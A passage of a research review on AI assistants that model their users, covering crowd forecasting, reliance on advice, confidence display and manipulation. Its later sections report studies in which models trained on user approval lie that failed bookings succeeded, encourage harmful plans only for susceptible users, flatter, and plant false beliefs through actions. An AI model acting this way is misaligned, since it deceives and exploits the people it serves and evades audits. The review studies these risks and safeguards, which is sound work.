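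No published trial seems to have compared an assistant like this with a generic one, so these benefits remain hypothetical. The assistant would also need accurate information about the forecaster. Jin and colleagues found that models are poor at inferring users' thoughts from a conversation, so the assistant would probably have to ask her what evidence she had used.

### When many people ask similar models

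The average of many people's estimates is often more accurate than most of the individual ones, because some people guess too high and others too low. This works less well when their errors are correlated. If each person's error has a standard deviation *s*, the errors average zero, and each pair has a correlation *r*, then for *N* people:

SD of the average's error = *s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*N*)

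Suppose people estimate the turnout at an election, and *s* is 10 percentage points. The table gives the typical error of their average.

| Correlation between errors | 10 people | 100 people | 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 5.3 | 4.6 | 4.5 |
| 0.8 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 8.9 |

A crowd keeps getting more accurate as it grows if its members' errors are independent. But when their errors have a correlation of 0.8, even 10,000 people are hardly more accurate than one, because averaging can't remove the error they share.

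AI can therefore make each person's forecasts more accurate while making the crowd's average less accurate. If an assistant reduces each person's typical error from 10 points to 7 but raises the correlation between people's errors from 0.2 to 0.8, the error of a 100-person average rises from 4.6 points to 6.3. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) cites a study in which AI advice improved individual accuracy but could reduce the crowd's. Schoenegger's results are mixed. Without the Bitcoin question, the overconfident assistant made individuals more accurate than the control group but nearly doubled the error of the group's median forecast, from 0.15 to 0.28 on the researchers' measure. With all six questions, it improved the median.

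The kind of help probably matters. Giving every forecaster the same number makes their errors more alike, but correcting one person's overconfidence and another's underconfidence doesn't necessarily have that effect.

Consulting several models may not restore the lost independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro answer 568 Metaculus questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Spiro compares this with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people, citing earlier research, and concludes that the three models act as a single source.

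That comparison may be misleading. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for every forecaster. Two people who guessed independently and at random, with a standard deviation of 20 points around 50%, would have errors with a correlation of about 0.86 on questions where half the events happen. Both would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. The figure of 0.77 is hard to interpret without the same calculation for individual people on the same questions. All three models overestimated how likely events were to happen, by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is better evidence of a shared bias.

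Spiro also tested whether the models' errors had spread to people, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The Metaculus community's forecasts moved towards what the models later predicted, but the models were often right, so people following the news would have moved the same way. After Spiro controlled for movement towards the true outcome, the models had no significant influence on the forecasts (p = 0.36).

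This doesn't rule out an influence, since the test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. Metaculus forecasters are also unusually skilled, with a community Brier score of 0.084 compared with 0.161 for the best of the three models, so they had little reason to copy an AI. Spiro also took the later forecasts from the first update after 1 February 2023, only months after ChatGPT's launch and more than a year before GPT-4o came out. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether people who regularly consult today's models make the same mistakes as one another.

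## Does advice improve when the AI models the person deciding?

An AI's advice can be accurate without leading to good decisions, because the person who receives it still has to decide whether to follow it. Suppose that on yes-or-no questions a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 75% of the time, and that their errors are independent. Out of 100 questions, we would expect:

- both to be right on 45
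- only the AI to be right on 30
- only the person to be right on 15
- both to be wrong on 10

When the person and the AI agree, she has no reason to change her answer, so the advice can affect her score only on the 45 questions where they disagree. If she follows right advice 80% of the time, she gains 24 of the 30 questions she would have got wrong alone. If she also follows wrong advice 60% of the time, she keeps only 6 of the 15 she had right. Adding the 45 questions that both got right, the pair scores 75, the same as if she had copied every answer from the AI. If she follows wrong advice only 20% of the time, she keeps 12 of the 15 and the pair scores 81.

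Researchers use the term complementarity for a result like 81, where a person and an AI together do better than either alone. It requires selective reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In this example, the AI is right twice as often as she is when they disagree, so she has to reject wrong advice at more than twice the rate at which she rejects right advice. The required ratio rises as the AI improves, reaching nearly 13 for an AI that is right 95% of the time.

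Real people fall well short of this. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) analysed over 41,000 judgements from ten datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. When the AI contradicted someone's first answer, people followed it in only 34% of cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of cases where it was wrong. At those rates, the pair in the example would score 67, better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone.

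Berger and colleagues propose that the person and the AI answer separately and, if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. This procedure doesn't depend on how people respond to advice. By recombining existing answers, they calculated that it would beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets, by about 4.5 percentage points overall. It needs a second person in 22–49% of cases, which is a lot of extra work, but it requires no information about anyone's mind. An assistant that models its user ought to beat this procedure as well as generic advice.

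### Do people notice when advice is wrong?

In *Confirmation bias* (2025), Recchia, Mangat and colleagues gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of the invented language Lojban. Each question had two possible answers. People first answered alone and then discussed the question with GPT-3.5, knowing it was usually but not always right. When asked directly, the model had got exactly three of each person's four questions right. Talking to it raised people's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.71, still significantly below the model's own 0.75.

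People did move towards the model's answer less when it was wrong. Some of this was luck, because the model sometimes changed its answer. In 72 conversations, the person ended up with the right answer after the model had started with a wrong one. In 20 of those, the model's own arguments supported the right answer. In most of the others, people had noticed contradictions in its answers or had pieced the right answer together from several questions.

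Half the participants also read arguments for both answers before the conversation. They did better on the questions the model got wrong, but their overall accuracy was not significantly higher, and the probabilities they gave were less accurate. The arguments seem to have made them more sceptical of the model in general.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. In the first three of its four experiments, psychology students answered 30 reasoning questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser, usually GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. On the first four questions, it was always right, right half the time, or always wrong, depending on the condition. On the fifth, it always disagreed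 with the student. The table shows how often students then switched to its answer.

| Fifth question | Students learned the right answers as they went | Assistant right on all earlier questions | Right on half | Wrong on all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the student was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| One the student was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| One the student had right and was sure about | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
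| One the student had right and was sure about | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Students who got feedback relied less on an assistant that had been wrong. For those who didn't, the assistant's record made no significant difference, and nearly half of them abandoned a right answer they had been sure of for one from an assistant that had been wrong every time. They were still somewhat sensitive to bad arguments. In the earlier conversations of the third experiment, students without feedback accepted 81% of the true answers that the assistant defended against their own and 48% of the false ones. But resisting one false answer didn't make them warier of the next.

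The fourth experiment replaced some of the assistants with human advisors. Across all conversations, including those where the advisor and the person agreed from the start, people ended up choosing GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and a human advisor's 65% of the time. In first conversations where the advisor and the person disagreed, the figures were 83% and 50%. People with an AI advisor that had always been right accepted its final answer 90% of the time, compared with 55% when it had been right half the time. A human advisor's record made no significant difference to how often people accepted their answer.

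These models were instructed to be as persuasive as possible, even about falsehoods, so the percentages are a poor guide to ordinary assistants. The result about feedback is more likely to apply to them, and it is a problem for most real advice. Someone who asks whether to change careers may wait years for the outcome, and will never learn how the alternative would have turned out.

Presenting advice better doesn't necessarily help people judge whether it is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four ways of showing the same kind of advice, with and without explanations and a breakdown by type of input. The fullest version raised the share of appropriate responses from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because people followed the advice more often, and they were no better at telling right advice from wrong.

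### Which facts to show

An assistant with some information about the user could instead change what it shows from moment to moment. In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2025) tried this with laypeople answering school science questions and doctors diagnosing fictional patients. Each participant worked through 30 problems with an AI's advice, saw the right answer after each one, and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

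Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust in it was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. The adaptive assistant therefore gave reasons for its answer when trust was below 5, and reasons the answer might be wrong when trust was above 8. Both changes improved the doctors' decisions. Giving supporting reasons every time made their decisions worse, so the benefit came at least partly from matching the explanation to the doctor's level of trust.

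Most of these tests used a simulated AI, but one used Llama-3.1-8B to advise the laypeople. In that test, when a person's trust was very low or very high and they had first disagreed with the model, their final decisions were right 67.8% of the time with the adaptive assistant and 58.4% without it.

This is some of the best evidence that modelling a decision-maker helps, but the groups had only 20 or 30 people each. An explanation can also change someone's trust, and so alter which later moments count in the comparison, which means the groups may not be fully comparable. The user model is a single number that the user supplies. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of the interaction, their best method's estimates had a correlation of only 0.51 with the trust people reported.

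A different system estimates whether a piece of information will help at all. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, define its value as:

value of information = probability of a wrong decision without it − probability of a wrong decision with it

If people misidentify a blurred photograph 40% of the time on their own and 25% of the time with an AI's suggestion, the suggestion has a value of 0.15, the reduction in their error rate. On other photographs, the suggestion may have a negative value because it misleads people. The system estimates these values from past decisions and shows the suggestion only where its value is positive and among the highest.

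Two studies with 545 people compared having the system choose when to show the AI's suggestion with letting people ask for it themselves. Accuracy on photographs was 80% when the system chose and 77% when people did. Accuracy at spotting fraudulent emails did not differ significantly (82% and 83%). People followed 85% of the email suggestions they hadn't asked for and 96% of those they had, which may explain why the system's choices did not help there. The values the system uses are for an average person, so it can't account for what a particular user already knows.

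People also draw conclusions from what an assistant leaves out. If it mentions only the roof of a house, a buyer may conclude that the roof is the main problem, or that everything else is fine. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) analyses this mathematically. Simple methods of choosing which facts to show are nearly optimal for people who take each fact at face value. For people who also consider why they are being shown a fact, the best methods are more complicated and can confuse the first group. An assistant would therefore need to identify which kind of reader it has.

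### When to speak

Penda Health, which runs primary care clinics in Kenya, used an AI tool called AI Consult to check clinicians' work. The first version gave feedback only when a clinician asked for it. According to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), clinicians used it in only about 60% of visits, so Penda redesigned it to give feedback automatically at key decisions, such as ordering tests or making a diagnosis, while interrupting as little as possible.

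A randomised trial then followed 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The tool read notes as clinicians typed them and flagged concerns. The medical information service epocrates reports that reviewers who didn't know which group a record came from judged the notes more complete, the diagnoses more appropriate and the treatment plans sounder with the tool. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, not a significant difference.

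Failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a worthwhile improvement. With about 4,850 patients in each group, it would have had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 2.0% to about 1.3% if patients had been randomly assigned individually. They were assigned in clusters, which lowers that chance. Some benefits may also take longer than two weeks to appear. One clinician told WNYC that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed.

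The trial compared the tool with usual care, not with the earlier version, so it doesn't measure how much the timing contributed. AI Consult also works from the clinician's notes, which rarely record everything the clinician has considered. If a test is missing from the plan, a reminder helps a clinician who forgot it, but it is a nuisance to one who decided against it. *More Than Irrational* (2025) sets out a formal model of an assistant that tries to distinguish these cases. The assistant estimates what the user still remembers and gives a hint only if the expected benefit is worth the interruption.

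An assistant can sometimes help by slowing the decision down. When laypeople's trust was above 8, Srinivasan and Thomason made them wait ten seconds after seeing the advice before they could answer, which made them accept wrong advice less often. When trust was low, delaying the advice with a message that the AI was thinking did not help.

### How to state confidence

Even calibrated confidence may mislead someone who has other information. Suppose an AI gives a 60% chance of drawing a red card in each of two rounds of a card game. In the first round, the pile is 70% red, but the few cards the player can see are mostly black. In the second, the pile is 50% red and the visible cards are mostly red. The AI's estimate is right on average, but a player who sensibly combines it with the cards she sees will be more confident of red in the second round, where red is less likely.

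Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, built a game like this and tested it on 703 people. For one group, they selected the visible cards so that players' impressions would often conflict with the AI's figure in this way. They then used other players' data to adjust the AI's figures to players' confidence in their own guesses, and gave the adjusted figures to a new group. The share of players who ended up with the best guess rose by about two percentage points. The evidence was strong for players who had started with the best guess and weak for those who hadn't. The gain is small for a game designed to produce the problem, but the adjustment requires asking the user only one extra question.

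In a later analysis of one experiment, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that the least confident people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time and the most confident 35.9%. An assistant with an estimate of someone's confidence could predict fairly well whether they would adopt its answer, and could explain that answer more fully when they were confident and probably wrong.

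Confidence expressed in words is harder to adjust than confidence expressed in numbers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) notes that people differ a lot in what they take "very confident" to mean, so the same sentence may reassure one user and worry another. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's own confidence moves towards the AI's, so an overconfident assistant can make its users overconfident.

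General warnings don't solve this. In an experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that telling them about the risks of using AI for health information lowered their trust in it but didn't make them more confident about when to rely on it. People who knew little about AI tended to lose the most trust. Such warnings may lead people to reject good advice along with bad.

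### Asking about goals first

The evidence is thinnest for the step a human adviser would probably take first, asking what the client wants. Nobody seems to have measured whether people make better decisions when an AI asks about their goals before advising them. MindZero, described earlier, inferred people's goals and saved them time on household tasks, but they already knew what they were trying to do.

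Mind modelling, the framework that Gena illustrates with the medication robot, is one way to decide when to ask. As in that example, the system keeps several hypotheses about a person, and it revises them over many conversations. It works in a loop with three steps:

1. Perception turns what the person says and does into evidence.
2. Mentalisation uses the evidence to update the hypotheses.
3. Action uses the updated hypotheses and the situation to choose what to say or do, and the person's response becomes new evidence.

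Gena doesn't prescribe a rule for the second step, but Bayes' rule is an obvious candidate. Suppose a client asks where to put her savings, and the assistant gives a 60% chance that she wants to buy a flat soon and a 40% chance that she is saving for retirement. She then asks about penalties for early withdrawal, a question three times as likely from someone buying a flat as from someone saving for retirement. The odds that she wants a flat rise from 1.5 to 4.5, which is a probability of about 82%. An assistant that kept only its best guess would now recommend an account with easy access, and would be wrong for nearly one such client in five. An assistant that kept both hypotheses could see that it was worth asking her which goal she had. If she mentioned her pension a month later, it could revise its estimate without starting again.

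Gena presents a conceptual framework for mind modelling and an implementation that is under way, but reports no test on people. Gena proposes evaluating the system by whether its hypotheses stay coherent over time, whether its revisions are plausible, and whether users find its explanations helpful. A system could do well on all three without improving anyone's decisions. Gena also warns that such a system may read too much into behaviour or act on guesses with too much confidence, and recommends cautious updates and a way for users to challenge what it has inferred.

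### Who decides what counts as better?

Most of these experiments had a right answer, so "better" meant more accurate. But accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. Suppose missing a cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Out of 100 patients, one doctor with an AI makes 19 mistakes, including 5 missed cancers, and another makes 25, including 2 missed cancers. The first doctor is more accurate, but her mistakes do as much harm as 64 unnecessary biopsies, compared with 43 for the second.

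The people affected may also weigh mistakes differently. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that a company selling an assistant to clinicians may worry more about doctors who trust it too much, because the company could be liable for the harm. Patients have just as much reason to worry about doctors who ignore good advice. In Kenya, the same tool had different results when measured by the reviewers' standard and by the patients' recovery.

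Personal decisions are harder because, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes, personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. One view is that the assistant should serve people's stated wishes, since they usually know their goals better than it does and have to live with the result. Frontier models were also poor at inferring users' thoughts in the ThoughtTrace study, so an assistant that overrides a request based on its guess about what the user really wants will often be wrong.

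The opposing view is that many requests rest on factual errors. A patient with a cold may ask for antibiotics because she wants to recover quickly, but granting her request wouldn't speed her recovery because antibiotics don't work on viruses. An AI that agrees with people can also discourage them from checking its advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* cites evidence that people examine an AI's reasoning less closely when they agree with its conclusion.

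In a case like the antibiotics, the assistant can respect both views by correcting the belief openly and leaving the goal and the final choice to the patient. This is harder when it can't tell an error from an unusual preference. Someone who keeps a losing investment may be misjudging its prospects, or may have reasons she hasn't mentioned. An assistant that assumes people choose sensibly will treat her mistake as a preference, while one that sees a bias in every unusual choice will try to correct people who know what they want. The assistant could tell her the relevant facts and see whether she changes her mind. But the students in Jones and colleagues' experiments often gave up right answers after a few minutes of conversation, so a change of mind is weak evidence that she had been wrong.

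## When does modelling people become a way to manipulate them?

Manipulation here means influencing people by deceiving them or exploiting a weakness, instead of giving them reasons they can judge for themselves. An assistant that detects a false belief can correct it, agree with it or take advantage of it, and all three require the same estimate of what the person thinks. How a trained model tends to use that estimate depends on what it was rewarded for. Correcting the belief usually earns a higher reward if the reward depends on how well the person does later, but agreeing may earn more if it depends on how pleased the person is at the end of the conversation.

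### Approval and later success

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared these two rewards by training small Llama models as shop assistants. The assistant could see every product's features, while the customer, played by a larger model, had to ask about them. The researchers scored the customer's real benefit as 0 if she bought nothing, −1 if she bought a product that lacked what she needed, and otherwise as the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price she paid.

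Suppose she wants a television with 8K resolution. At the end of the conversation, she can rate only what she expects to get:

expected benefit = P(it has 8K) × benefit if it does + P(it does not) × benefit if it does not

If a shopper thinks there is an even chance that a television has 8K, and it would be the cheapest suitable one if it did, her expected benefit from buying it is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. An assistant that falsely assures her it has 8K might raise her confidence to 95% and her expected benefit to 0.9, but the television still lacks 8K, so the real benefit is −1.

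When simulated customers rated the assistant immediately, training raised their satisfaction while their real benefit fell below zero. In one example, the assistant claimed that two products had 8K resolution when none did. Liang and colleagues then showed the simulated customers the likely outcome of their purchases before asking for ratings, and both satisfaction and benefit rose. An online study with real people also favoured the assistant trained this way.

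### Learning whom to exploit

A reward for approval can also teach a model to treat people differently. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on simulated users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model learned to say that a booking had succeeded when it had failed with an error the user could not see.

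In another setting, users asked a chatbot therapist for support with harmful plans such as taking drugs or stealing. The researchers made just 2% of these users susceptible, meaning that these users rewarded the model for encouraging them. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the therapist. The model learned to encourage the susceptible users and gave the others appropriate advice. The same happened when the descriptions did not mention gullibility. The researchers had not told the model to look for vulnerable people, but it earned the most approval by distinguishing them from other users.

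Common tests for flattery and toxic language missed the problem, because a model that misbehaves with 2% of users behaves normally with everyone else. Ordinary safety training improved the scores on these tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the lies, but the model began to talk users out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such bad weather.

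The study shows that a model can learn to exploit a small group of users without anyone intending it. We can't infer how often real products behave like this, because the users were simulated and the researchers designed some of them to reward harm.

### Flattery

Real people also reward flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people who used a flattering AI trusted it more, rated its answers higher and were more likely to say they would use it again than people who used a less flattering one. Those who used the flattering AI were also less willing to repair a conflict with someone else, perhaps partly because its answers mentioned the other person less often.

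Human ratings are probably not the whole cause of flattery, however. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets in which people had chosen between AI answers. People chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one dataset, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. Training could still amplify a weak preference, but the researchers did not test this by training models on the datasets.

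The researchers did test another possible cause, the written criteria that language models often use to score answers during training. When they asked a model to write criteria for "social harmony", the criteria rewarded avoiding corrections even when the user was factually wrong. They trained a small model with criteria for 20 such values, and in every case it more often agreed inappropriately than a model trained with the opposite criteria. The average gap was about three points. They chose values likely to have this effect, so the gap is not an estimate of what ordinary training would produce.

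A user profile had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues sent 14 models messages in which a user made a false or doubtful claim, and counted how often the models agreed when they should have corrected or qualified it. Adding a one-paragraph description of the user before the message raised this rate by 7.0 percentage points on average, while a description of someone else made little difference. Models also agreed inappropriately with 34% of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14% for users who seemed open to it. The models apparently detect that a person does not want to be corrected, and often respond by agreeing.

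Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found a similar effect with profiles drawn from two weeks of real conversations with 38 students. The profiles made Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% more agreeable when giving personal advice, but did not significantly change how agreeable GPT-5.1 was.

A model can flatter someone without understanding much about them. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to the same question with different user profiles. Most of the flattering answers were to questions where nearly any profile produced flattery. Only 5.5% were to questions where a quarter of the profiles or fewer did. This seems to conflict with Bhattacharjee and colleagues' finding that another user's description made little difference. But they had written each message to suit a particular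 user, so that user's description made the claim in the message more natural.

### Changing beliefs through actions

An AI agent can also influence what people believe by controlling what they see. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, June 2026) tests this with a reversed Sally–Anne test, in which the model has to give Sally a false belief instead of predicting what she will do. The model can send characters in and out of rooms, move objects and change their properties, but it cannot tell anyone anything. One solution is to let Sally see the marble in the basket, send her out, and then move the marble.

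The researchers gave six models and 40 people 600 such tasks. Some tasks required several beliefs at once, or a belief about what someone else believed. In 440 of the 600, at least one belief had to be false. For each task, the researchers also wrote a story in which the goal had already been achieved, and asked the models questions about it. The table shows how often four of the models succeeded on the 440 tasks.

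| Model | Answering all the questions | Producing the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |

Two older Claude Haiku models almost never produced the required beliefs. Three of the models in the table show the familiar gap between identifying a mental state and using it, but GPT-5 does not. GPT-5 was also the only model to outperform people, although its success varied more between settings, such as a hotel and a hospital. Newer models may well do better.

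True beliefs were easier to produce than false ones for both models and people. Slater and colleagues call this a positive signal for alignment, but I find it only slightly reassuring. False beliefs are harder because the model has to hide something, and the difference was much smaller for GPT-5. The models were also following instructions, so the test measures their ability to deceive rather than their tendency to do so. Unlike real people, the characters went wherever the model sent them. Still, an office assistant that decides which emails its user sees first has a similar kind of control, and checking only its written answers would miss any misuse of that control.

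### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues had AI systems and people try to change strangers' opinions on British political issues by text. AI moved opinion by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for elite competitive debaters and 6.9 for professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and canvassers by 7.

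The debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for hours and competed for cash prizes. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them did not significantly improve their results. But when the researchers limited the AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Across people and AI systems, persuasiveness correlated closely with the number of claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people mostly could not tell them apart.

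Covert persuasion has been much weaker in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (November 2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 Americans a chatbot for everyday use. For one group, the chatbot argued against the user's own view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the topic came up naturally. After eight weeks, this moved support for a $1,500 monthly payment by 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7). In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end moved support by 21 points.

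The chatbot with hidden arguments raised basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the group never encountered the topic, even after the researchers added prompts about the economy. People whose earlier conversations offered more openings for it had over twice as many persuasive exchanges but were no more persuaded. The hidden arguments were probably weak because they were so brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

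The gap between 1 and 21 points is partly due to timing. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while the covert arguments were spread over weeks, so some of their effect may already have faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again after five to ten months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

Covert persuasion also has a downside for the company. Users in that group were slightly more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it. The instructions were deliberately restrained, so a company could push users harder, but they would then be more likely to notice.

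### Does it help to know the person?

None of these results shows that AI persuades by understanding individuals. The best evidence on this comes from an earlier set of experiments with 76,977 people, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). Some models received the person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and some were also trained to use details such as age and party. On average, this information added 0.43 points to the effect of a conversation, and no method of using it added more than one point. Models told to focus on facts and evidence shifted opinions 2.3 points more than models told only to be persuasive.

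Smaller studies have found mixed effects from personalising persuasion. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) found that personalised appeals raised donations in one of its two studies. In both, appeals tailored to the wrong kind of person did worse than generic ones, so a poor model of someone can make persuasion less effective. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4 beat human debaters when it had demographic information about its opponent, but also large studies in which such targeting made little difference. Only one of the studies reviewed in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) had explicitly used personalisation.

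So far, the amount of information in an argument seems to matter more than whom it is aimed at. But a small average effect can hide a large one on a few people. If tailoring moved 2% of people by 20 points and nobody else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what the large experiments found. Nothing suggests this happened, but a small average can't rule out the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues produced. The experiments also used little information about each person compared with what an assistant could learn over months of conversation.

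### What people never told the system

An assistant can infer things its user has not chosen to reveal. In Jain and colleagues' study, students used a chatbot for everyday tasks, and models then guessed their political views from the conversations. Participants found GPT-4.1 Mini's understanding of their views somewhat accurate in 71% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4's in 45%. Seventeen of the 38 participants called themselves liberal or very liberal and ten moderate, so a guess of "fairly liberal" would often have seemed about right. When the guess was accurate, the models' explanations of political topics came closer to the user's views. A user who didn't know about the inference could easily mistake such an explanation for a neutral one.

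Personalisation may affect how much people reveal. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people talked to a chatbot about relationships on five consecutive days. Some versions of the chatbot had access to earlier conversations or a summary of a personal questionnaire. How close people felt to the chatbot depended more on repeated use than on personalisation, but the personalised versions changed how people shared information and sought advice.

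The version with a memory used summaries of earlier conversations. In a system like this, deleting a message doesn't necessarily remove information about its writer from the summaries. People can also transfer such records between assistants. Velez and colleagues asked participants who already used another assistant to have it write a document about their preferences, which their new chatbot could use.

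### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Gena recommends letting people read and correct what a system has inferred about them. This is an obvious remedy for wrong inferences, and users of the dashboard described earlier said it helped them notice biased answers. No published trial seems to have tested whether people are treated better after correcting such a record. Correction might even increase flattery, because in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' tests an accurate profile produced much more inappropriate agreement than one describing somebody else. A system can also exploit a correct inference as easily as a mistaken one.

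Consent has not been properly tested either. People can agree to let an assistant remember what they say without knowing what it will infer. Telling them that an AI is trying to persuade them may not protect them much. In Velez and colleagues' trial, people readily recognised that the open conversation was meant to persuade them, but it still moved them by 21 points. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

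Limits on use have somewhat better support. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest withholding the profile when a task calls for factual correction, which would remove the flattery the profile causes. But the assistant would have to recognise those tasks, and it could still pick up cues from the conversation. Even without a profile, the conversation raised inappropriate agreement by about two points. A ban on profiles may not be necessary, however. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini but by only 0.3 in Claude Opus 4.6, so a model can have information about a user without flattering her much more.

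Outside audits could help enforce such limits. Velez and colleagues propose sending chatbots the same questions repeatedly to detect when the answers become more political. An auditor who always posed as the same ordinary user would have missed the AI therapist that misled 2% of its clients, so audits also need to vary who seems to be asking. If the system is an agent, they would have to cover its actions as well as its answers.

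Rewards tied to later outcomes deal with the cause most directly, and Liang and colleagues' results suggest that they can work. But a rating given after the outcome can still come too soon to reflect the harm. In one of Williams and colleagues' settings, users asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead enjoyed it at first and gave the chatbot better ratings, so it learned to play down the risks.

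In a shop, a developer can check whether the television has 8K. With advice about smoking, the outcome may be decades away, and with advice about a relationship, people may disagree about what a good outcome is. Simulating the outcome avoids the wait, but it requires predicting how the person's life would go, and the forecasting studies described earlier suggest that models are much better at predicting averages than individual outcomes.
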